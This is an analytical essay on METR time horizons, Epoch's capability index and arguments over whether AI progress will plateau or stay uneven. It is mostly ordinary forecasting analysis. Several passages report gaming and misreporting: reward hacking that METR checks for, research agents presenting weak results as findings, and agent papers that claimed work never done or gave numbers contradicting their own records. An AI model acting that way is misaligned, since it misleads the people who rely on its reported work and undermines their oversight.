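The single sigmoid already had a problem when the paper appeared. Seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, METR had added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its list with a time horizon well above three hours. Later models had much longer horizons, and *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the miss as its main example of a plateau predicted too early. The figures below come from METR's January note, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by the METR researcher Cotra (2026), and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The last column divides each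 estimate by the sigmoid's implied ceiling of 200 minutes.

| Model | Added to METR's list | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | at least 4.8 |

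Opus 4.5 alone would not refute the sigmoid, because the bottom of its interval is below the three-hour ceiling. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are entirely above it, which is incompatible with a plateau there even though the exact numbers are unreliable. The intervals are very wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert.

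They don't fit linear growth either, another possibility that Ge and colleagues mention. A straight line through o3 and GPT-5 would have reached only about four hours by May 2026.

The two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. Both forecasts were too low up to May. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months gives a time horizon of about five and a half hours by May, which is below the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview.

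A rough calculation suggests that the two-part model would level off at a time horizon somewhere between 12 and 15 hours. By June 2026 it should have reached about six hours. Reasoning would then be at half its ceiling, so the reasoning factor could almost double again, and base capability would have only a little growth left. METR's central estimate for Mythos Preview is already above the 12-to-15-hour range, though the bottom of its interval is not.

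Newer evidence also counts against a plateau in mid-2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America reported exponential growth in some capabilities. That growth came only a few months after the flattening should have begun, so it is stronger evidence against a sudden halt than against a gradual slowdown.

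These results rule out a plateau in 2025 at about three hours, and they make one in 2026 at around 12 hours unlikely. They do not refute the idea that growth depends on a series of breakthroughs. A supporter could reply that some new technology arrived in time, add a third sigmoid and move the plateau to 2028, but the same reply could be made after any amount of further growth. The idea is useful as a forecast only if its supporters can recognise the next technology, and estimate how much it can add, before the time horizons have gone up.

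### A one-time gain from reinforcement learning?

A milder view expects growth to continue, but at the pace it had before the recent acceleration in METR's data. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, compared with about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 alone at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

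The post attributed much of the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Developers had used little computing power for it before 2024, so they could increase it very quickly. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the computing power used to train a model, a 50-fold increase in it raises the total by only about half. Once it takes half, a tenfold increase raises the total more than fivefold. The post therefore predicted that the fast pace would fade in 2026 or 2027 and the doubling time would return to seven months.

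This is a better argument for a slowdown than the fitted sigmoids because it includes a cause and a prediction of when that cause should weaken. But progress during the scale-up was less dramatic than this explanation might suggest. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments that large increases in reinforcement learning could bring time horizons to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was just over two hours. He estimated that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

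Part of the acceleration may also come from how progress is measured. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. This would have made progress look faster while models were in that range, but it can't explain growth after GPT-5, whose time horizon was already well above 30 minutes.

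Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several possible trends to early data and checked how well each predicted later models' results. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures: METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and Epoch's general index, which combines many benchmarks. The best description was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as the one for models without reasoning. A purely one-time gain would have produced the jump without changing the slope. The steeper trend could still be temporary, because the scale-up of reasoning models might not have ended when Epoch published this in April 2026. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

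The evidence from 2026 so far mostly goes against a return to the old pace. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and the estimate for Mythos Preview in May 2026, the time horizon doubled about every three months. Even the lowest value in the interval for Mythos Preview gives a doubling time of less than five months.

Epoch's general index gives a rough check on the following months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gain of about 1.5 points a month. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That model was available by October 2026, so scores have risen by at least 1.1 points a month since GPT-5. On this measure, progress may have slowed by up to a quarter, while a return to the pace before reasoning models would have been a slowdown of half or more.

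Time horizons at 80% success offer some support for the slowdown. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that they rose quickly until o3 and then returned to roughly their earlier slope, and another that Opus 4.6 was still on that line. The figures tdo lists for 2025 agree with this. The 80% time horizon grew only from 20 minutes for o3 to 25 for GPT-5, which would mean a doubling time of almost a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but growth at 80% success matters because an employer who wants to hand over work needs a model that succeeds much more than half the time.

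Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related case using data on work inside OpenAI. The length of real tasks that models could complete there with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Real projects differ from METR's tasks in many ways, so this may show uneven progress rather than a slowdown.

The most striking evidence for continued rapid progress comes from a single company, Anthropic, whose internal data METR examined for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, the period of the supposed one-time boom, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.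 METR cautions that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

METR thought more than half of this acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. If so, the post could be right that the boost from reinforcement learning was temporary but wrong about the overall pace, because another source of growth had taken over. Ge and colleagues' two-part model has the same pattern with one fewer technology.

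A return to the old pace would delay the outcome projected in the extrapolation argument but not prevent it. Time horizons must double seven times to go from 16 hours to a 2,000-hour working year, which would take about two years at 3.5 months per doubling or four years at seven months. The models would also keep their gains from the faster period. According to *METR Time Horizons*, two years at the faster rate make time horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been.

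## The case that progress will stay uneven

Someone can expect AI to keep improving quickly and still doubt that it will become superhuman at whatever it now does badly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known people who hold this kind of view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

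The essay distinguishes the invention of new methods, such as language models, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and from adoption, when people and firms decide to use the products. Each stage has its own maximum speed. A model might read X-rays better than any radiologist in a laboratory test, but turning it into a product that fits a hospital's routine could take years, and it could be longer still before most hospitals buy it.

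This claim is mainly about AI's effects, while the extrapolation argument is about its abilities. Both could be right about the X-ray model, so the essay is only a partial objection. It goes further when it calls the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they give no probabilities.

Narayanan has since said, in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In a separate note, he predicts that people will hand over to AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. He also sets aside the weaknesses in creativity and judgement that his research found in AI agents, because developers might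 overcome them soon.

That concedes a lot to the extrapolation argument, which is about stated tasks. Narayanan still disputes that automating a task automates the job around it, and he gives software as an example. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and they release software only moderately faster. This is good evidence for his point about jobs, but it isn't evidence that the task itself resists improvement, since models did learn to write the code.

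Kapoor and colleagues make the claim about ability in their November 2026 essay, which describes a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, takes a similar position. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he fully expects models to be superhuman at engineering for large groups of AI chips within a few years, but he doesn't expect this to make them "dramatically different in nature".

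### Why checkable work improves faster

The usual explanation for the chasm is reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that contributed to the recent speed-up. For a programming problem, it works roughly like this:

1. The model attempts the same problem many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example by running the code against a set of tests.
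3. Training adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the better attempts becomes more likely, and whatever it did in the worse ones less likely.
4. The process repeats with thousands of other problems.

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, at least a few successes among them, and a reliable score that takes little effort to produce. Code and mathematics provide all three, and Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in both.

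Reinforcement learning works poorly on problems that a model almost never solves. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 64 attempts, that chance is 47% if the success rate is 1%, but 0.6% if the success rate is 0.01%. When every attempt fails equally, there is no better attempt to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason extrapolation works better for tasks that models can already do occasionally. Developers can get around this by starting with easier problems or giving partial credit, but both require someone to know what partial success looks like.

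Choosing a research direction is much harder to train this way. It can take years to find out whether a direction was good, and experts may disagree even then. A laboratory can't have the same team try 64 directions from the same starting point and compare the results. Managing people raises similar problems. A manager who handles a dispute badly may not find out until someone resigns six months later, and the resignation may have had another cause. Developers could have the model practise on simulated employees, which would give fast feedback, but the model would then learn what works on the simulated employees, which may not work on real ones.

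An unreliable score can be worse than a slow one. Suppose a model produces good research plans 1% of the time, and a grader passes every good plan but also 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, the grader passes 100 good ones and 495 bad ones. Training then reinforces about five bad plans for every good one, and the model mostly learns to write bad plans that pass. Automatic tests can also reward bad work. METR has people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the task properly.

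The mechanism explains a difference in speed better than a permanent barrier, and it doesn't explain all the unevenness we see. Agents also do badly at some work that can be checked. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

Epoch AI's InnovationEval is a clearer example because it tests invention but scores the result numerically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how frontier models tried to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The frontier models could run experiments to see how much each idea helped, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human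 technique's gain.

So a task can have a clear score and still be hard for models if good ideas are rare and each attempt is expensive. Verifiability is best treated as a matter of degree that depends on how quickly and cheaply a model can get the result of an attempt.

### How much the rates differ

The extrapolation argument depends less on whether models are uneven today than on whether their weak skills improve more slowly than their strong ones. In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on existing benchmarks from several fields, including mathematics, science questions, programming, computer use, video and self-driving. METR describes the exponential trends across domains as similar, though the absolute time horizons differ. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, with a median of about four months.

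The levels of performance were also very far apart. The 2025 article *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks that took people a median of about 112 seconds. The best systems at the time scored a little over 40%, while people scored about 73%. The same generation of AI could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

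These levels are out of date, but the spread in doubling times still matters because a hundredfold gap takes two years to close at 3.6 months per doubling and 9.4 years at 17 months. The table adds the 17-month doubling time to the earlier calculation of how long it would take to reach a 2,000-hour time horizon.

| Time horizon today | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 17 months |
|---|---|---|
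| 1 hour | 3.3 years | 15.5 years |
| 36 seconds | 5.3 years | 24.9 years |

The task on which models start weak but improve quickly reaches the same level ten years before the task on which they start strong but improve slowly. At the two growth rates in the table, performance on two tasks that start at the same level differs by a factor of about 240 after three years.

METR's study contains evidence for both sides. The median doubling time of four months suggests that fast growth isn't limited to software, which supports the extrapolation argument. A doubling time of 17 months is still exponential growth, but at that rate a task that starts far behind won't reach superhuman performance within a few years.

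One weakness of the study is that, on some of the benchmarks, the length of a task did not predict how hard it was for models. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against task length and finding the task length at which it crosses 50%. If models do about as well on long tasks as on short ones, the curve is nearly flat and the crossing point can land almost anywhere, so a doubling time calculated from it means little.

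The other weakness, which is more serious for this dispute, is that such a comparison can only include fields that already have a benchmark whose score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The study therefore compares rates mostly among tasks for which feedback is fairly easy to get. We can't use it to estimate the doubling time for choosing a research direction, or to determine whether that skill has one.

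Newer figures come from real work, although they aren't broken down by field. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's. If time horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would be a lag of only a year and a half. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, as we would expect if progress stays uneven.

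### Do skills carry over?

The first reply is that models may not need direct training on open-ended tasks. A model that learns to debug a large program has to form a plan, notice when it isn't working and try something else, and a scientist or a manager needs the same habits. If these habits transfer, progress on checkable tasks will also improve performance on open-ended ones. Newsroom America's report calls the extent of this transfer the central question.

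METR has some evidence of uneven progress within software. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and METR says their performance "drops substantially" under holistic scoring, which judges the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. So even in the field with the most training, agents have improved more at passing tests than at doing the job well.

The most detailed evidence on research comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power to answer each question and write its own paper. The human papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. The people who wrote them graded the agent's papers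 as they would conference submissions, and could judge the work in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions much like the ones the human authors had chosen. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

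The agents' habit of correcting mistakes seems to have transferred to small steps but not to the project as a whole. They explored several directions and reversed small decisions, as a programmer does when debugging. But both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and neither changed its basic approach after that. They finished with hours left and less than half the model budget spent, although their papers didn't meet their own standard.

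Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But the study comes from the same circle of researchers as the "growing chasm" essay, which cites it as evidence, and it can't show that the chasm is growing, because that would take measurements at two or more times. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models, which would help with this. A verdict of "reject" is also a coarse measure, since research can get much better and still be rejected.

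### Can AI graders replace tests?

The second reply is that another AI model could supply the missing score. It could read a thousand research plans in an afternoon, which no panel of professors will do. But the earlier example shows that this depends on the model's accuracy, because when good work is rare, a grader that wrongly passes even 5% of bad work does more harm than good.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues is partly encouraging, because it shows that AI graders can recognise some bad research even when the author is also an AI. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the AI reviews never recommended acceptance.

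The agents made poor use of these reviews, mostly adding caveats and carrying on. A model that ignores advice during one project might still learn from it if training turned the advice into a reward, so this doesn't refute the reply. For that to work, however, the grader has to tell which of two flawed papers is better, rather than reject both. In the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, models are still worse than people at one task of this sort, scoring philosophical arguments.

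A rubric, or list of conditions that good work must meet, can make the grader's job easier. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a rubric-based test built with scientists at US national laboratories. Each scientist contributed an unpublished idea for following up a paper in their field, along with the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine frontier agents each wrote 15 papers in subjects such as plasma physics and quantum computing.

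None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an honesty check that compared each paper with the evidence. They failed most often because the agent claimed work it had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. A grader that read only the finished papers could have missed this, and training on its scores would have rewarded convincing fabrications.

Rubrics can make some open-ended work verifiable. These problems had no reference answers, but the scientists' conditions made it possible to grade them. If developers paid enough experts to write rubrics, they could train models on parts of scientific research that no automatic test covers today. But every rubric takes an expert's time, which automatic tests in code and mathematics don't require for each problem.

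Rubrics also may not be enough to make a model superhuman. The scientists' conditions are only necessary, so a paper could meet them all and still be dull. A rubric contains only what its author already knows about good work. A proof checker doesn't have this limit, because it can confirm a proof that no mathematician would have thought of. An expert can sometimes recognise work better than their own, as a good editor does with a novel, but a model far beyond its graders would have to persuade them that an unfamiliar choice was right. In business strategy or management, the graders might have to wait years to find out whether it was.

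### Effort aimed at weak spots

The third reply is that developers work on weaknesses directly instead of waiting for skills to transfer from other tasks. When a weakness becomes well known, they collect data on it, hire experts and build practice environments. Progress on a weak task may therefore speed up because people complain about it, and its past doubling time would then be a poor guide to future progress.

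Developers have strong reasons to automate AI research, and Owen and Bye note that leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers. If effort were enough to fix a weakness, open-ended research should be one of the first skills to improve. In mid-2026 agents could do the engineering but not the research, and in October their best attempt at invention reached 15% of the human result. These are early results from a new kind of test, and the next few rounds will give a better idea of the rate of progress. Weaknesses that cost nobody much money, such as trouble scheduling shifts at a small charity, will get far less attention.

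Progress in engineering could also make some research judgement checkable. Lambert expects coding agents to make experiments much easier to run over the next few years, so that good ideas become the scarce part of AI research. Researchers, or models in training, could then find out sooner which ideas work, at least where a computer can run the experiment. The same change would do little for a model learning to manage a team, because consequences such as resignations would still take six months to appear.

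## How the doubling of capability is measured

Supporters and critics of the extrapolation argument both cite METR's time horizons as evidence about premise 1, that some measure of capability grows exponentially. What the premise implies depends on how METR derives a number of hours from a set of software tasks.

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete because, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. A model might write any one function of a program correctly and still lose track during an afternoon of debugging. METR also found that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

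### From tasks to a time horizon

METR gets from tasks to a time horizon roughly as follows:

1. Its staff assemble self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Skilled contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average, do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours.
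3. The model attempts each task six times, with the same instructions and tools as the people.
4. METR fits a curve of success against task length and reads off the 50% point.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length in minutes, α is higher for stronger models, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The log-odds use the natural logarithm. At a 50% success rate the odds are 1, so the log-odds are 0 and log₂(t) = α/β. The time horizon is therefore 2^(α/β) minutes.

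For a hypothetical model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, α/β is 7 and the time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The table shows the rest of its curve.

| Task length | log₂(t) | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 3 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 5 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 7 | 0 | 50% |
| 512 minutes (8.5 hours) | 9 | −1.2 | 23% |
| 2,048 minutes (34 hours) | 11 | −2.4 | 8% |

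An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which this model reaches on 26-minute tasks. Its 50% and 80% time horizons are close to GPT-5's, which were 137 and 25 minutes.

METR plots the time horizons of frontier models against their release dates and fits an exponential. Two models are enough for a rough estimate of the doubling time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 137 minutes. That is 5.1 doublings in 29 months, or one every 5.7 months.

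Exponential growth is not built into the method. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates play no part in estimating the time horizons, and although they criticise the estimates, they don't challenge the growth. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, to the models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than either.

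### The record so far

The March 2025 paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, bringing the total to 228. METR then made new estimates for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and a few old ones, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

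Most of the new estimates fell within the error ranges of the old ones, but the revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. Small changes in the estimates for individual models can evidently shift the doubling time that much, so quoting it to the nearest day overstates its precision.

The bigger problem was that METR was running out of hard tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set nearly saturated. The set had 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Fitting a curve gives a good estimate of the 50% point only if the model often fails on the longer tasks.

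The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May was so uncertain because only five tasks were 16 hours or longer. If those five tasks alone determined the curve, solving three of them instead of two would multiply the estimated time horizon by about 2.5. The success rate would rise from 40% to 60%, which increases the log-odds by 0.81. With β at 0.6, that amounts to 1.35 doublings.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR called the model roughly on trend, based partly on extra evidence from Anthropic, but it could no longer have detected an unusually large jump in capability using these tasks alone.

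The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues uses a new set with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The older figures roughly agree: going from GPT-5's 137 minutes to a 40-hour week takes 4.1 doublings, and GPT-6 Astra was available within 14 months of GPT-5, which gives 3.4 months per doubling. This comparison is loose because the two time horizons come from different sets of tasks.

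The new set is less accurate because, according to Faisal, METR estimated most of its human times instead of measuring them. Measuring times for long tasks takes a lot of specialist work. If two people each attempted 50 tasks of 32 hours, the work would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half for one full-time expert, and some attempts would fail.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to human working time, not to how long the model can work alone. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

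A model cannot reach a long time horizon by doing many short tasks. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could solve them in parallel. The long tasks METR has in mind are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks that a model always solves and tasks that it always fails. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, which are close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. This is more useful to an employer than a 50% chance on every task, because people can learn which kinds of task to hand over. But running the model again will not help with the third it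 always fails.

A model's time horizon is much shorter when the work must be reliable. The invented model above reaches a 99% success rate, or log-odds of 4.6, only on tasks of about 38 seconds, which is 7.7 doublings below its 50% time horizon. Models would need a little over two years to become that reliable on two-hour tasks if the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, and four and a half years if it doubled every seven months.

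Those figures take the curve much further than the data can support. METR does not publish time horizons at 99% reliability, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. If 2% of the tasks have a faulty scoring program, even a perfect model cannot reach 99%. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but this is a guess based on the two levels it can measure.

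An eight-hour time horizon does not mean that AI can do any eight-hour job. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR also warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record. In August 2026 the chart lacked figures for two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

### Human times and tidy tasks

Two common criticisms are that METR's figures for how long tasks take humans are unreliable and that its tasks are unlike real work. Both are largely correct, but they weaken the estimates of time horizons more than the estimate of the doubling time.

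The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the first criticism by reanalysing METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats its figure for how long a human takes on each task as exact, even when it comes from only a few attempts or an expert's guess. METR also ignores failed human attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a usable measurement.

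Allowing for this uncertainty widened the error ranges on the time horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by between 28% and 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. If METR consistently hired unusually fast or slow people, every time horizon could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

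If every human time is too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor, and the ratio between any two models stays the same. The doubling time can change only if that factor varies with task length. ErnestScribbler notes that it could vary if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data could not rule out.

Going from GPT-4's four minutes to Mythos Preview's 16 hours takes 7.9 doublings. If typical experts would need twice as long as METR's figures on the longest tasks, but no longer on the short ones, there would have been 8.9 doublings in the same period, and the doubling time would be about 11% shorter. If they would instead need only half as long as METR's figures on the longest tasks, the doubling time would be about 14% longer.

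The same error matters more over a short period. If METR overestimated the time people need for the longest tasks by a factor of two, a true doubling time of 4.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would appear to be 3.4 months. The long-run trend is therefore fairly secure, but the recent acceleration depends more on METR's guesses about how long the tasks would take people.

The second criticism is that the tasks leave out features of real work. Contractors who are new to a project are slow, as a new employee would be. On some tasks from METR's own maintenance work, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the contractors, so a 16-hour time horizon may correspond to less than two hours of work for people who know the code well. Real tasks also tend to have vague goals and involve other people.

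METR accepts all this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a freelancer with little or no context. The tasks are tidy so that people and models start with the same information.

If the tidiness of the tasks multiplies every time horizon by the same factor, models will reach the same horizons on messy work after a fixed delay. For a factor of ten, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months per doubling. The delay would keep growing if models improved more slowly on messy work, as Naam argues they do, based on companies' internal data.

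### Equal multiples may not be equal gains

METR assumes in fitting its curve that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line in log₂ of task length with a flexible curve that could rise quickly in some places and slowly in others. In a second version, each task also had its own hidden difficulty, partly shared with similar tasks. They held back part of the data each time and checked how well each version predicted it.

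Both versions generally did better than the straight line. METR had tried flexible curves earlier without success, probably because it fitted a separate curve for each model instead of one for all of them. The new curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat and doublings are easy to achieve.

Nguyen and Fithian confirm an earlier METR finding that predictions improve when all models share the same slope, β. With a shared β, the time horizon at 80% success is always the same fraction of the one at 50%, so both must grow at the same rate. This weakens an argument for a slowdown, which is that 80% time horizons seemed to grow slowly between o3 and GPT-5. The slower growth may be noise in the two models' separately fitted slopes.

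Fitting a single curve to tasks of all lengths can distort the estimated time horizon. Opus 4.6, for example, failed some of the very short tasks. If we count those failures as successes, its estimated time horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This is a fault in the estimate, since solving more tasks cannot make a model less capable.

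### The missing unit of capability

Minutes are a sensible unit for the length of a task, but nobody has shown that they are also a unit of capability. This more basic objection applies even if METR estimates every time horizon perfectly.

Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this seven-hour gain would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that about two models released less than three months apart. At 80% success, the gain would be about 40% of all earlier progress, which is still hard to believe.

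The same results look exponential when measured by time horizon but roughly linear when measured by the share of tasks solved. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to solving about six percentage points more of the set. A doubling time of seven months therefore means a gain of about ten points a year, and a doubling time of 3.6 months means about 20. A plot of the share of tasks solved would show two fairly straight lines, with an upward bend in 2024.

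The exponential may arise partly because the time people need tends to multiply as problems get harder. A person might add two numbers in seconds, spend an hour on a school geometry problem and need months to learn enough to attempt a question from a doctoral exam. Studies of test-takers similarly find that differences in difficulty and ability multiply the time taken. If each equal step in difficulty doubles the time people need, a model that improves by one step every seven months will double its time horizon every seven months, even though its own progress is steady.

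The formula for the curve has the same ambiguity. The time horizon is 2^(α/β), so it doubles whenever α rises by β. The same models can therefore be described by a straight line in α or an exponential in minutes.

The extrapolation argument still holds if "exponential" only describes the chosen unit, because changing the unit doesn't change the predicted dates. If the trend continues, models will reach 2,000-hour tasks on the same day whether we plot minutes or α. Time also matters in practice in a way that α doesn't, since employers pay for work by the hour and a tool that handles jobs twice as long may be worth far more to them.

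The objection does show that exponential growth need not soon close every gap in ability. Ten doublings of the time horizon might be only ten ordinary increases in ability, and nobody knows how many such increases separate an average programmer from the best one.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The main alternative to METR's measure is Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its formula looks a lot like METR's:

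log-odds of a model's score = a × (C − D)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, two units above scores 88%, and three units above scores 95%.

METR's formula bases the difficulty of a task on how long people take to do it. Epoch instead estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together from the table of scores. It can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark by using other models that were run on both benchmarks. This allows the index to cover about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that the result is harder to interpret because it isn't tied to anything outside the scores.

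The index's zero and the size of one point are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 therefore doesn't mean it is 11% more capable than GPT-5. Comparing gaps between scores also requires assuming that going from 50% to 73% takes as much extra ability as going from 88% to 95% on a benchmark with the same a.

The index rises approximately linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady gains in points correspond to repeated doublings of the time horizon. The index's rise in roughly straight lines is therefore consistent with exponential growth in time horizons, though people sometimes cite one chart against the other. The relationship is close enough that forecasters use the index to estimate time horizons METR has not measured. The benchmark side of Naam's comparison with workplace data consists of such estimates.

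Epoch AI found that the index and METR's time horizons both started rising faster when reasoning models appeared in 2024. This may not be independent confirmation, because both measures could have the same flaw. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, the tasks reasoning models do best. The newer benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones.

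METR's task set has a similar divide. Roughly the easiest quarter consists of very short, single-step tasks, and most of the rest need many steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 20-step task 12% of the time. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the same task 36% of the time, so a five-point gain on a single step produces a 24-point gain on the long task. Steady improvement could therefore look like an acceleration when models move from short tasks to long ones, as they did around 2024.

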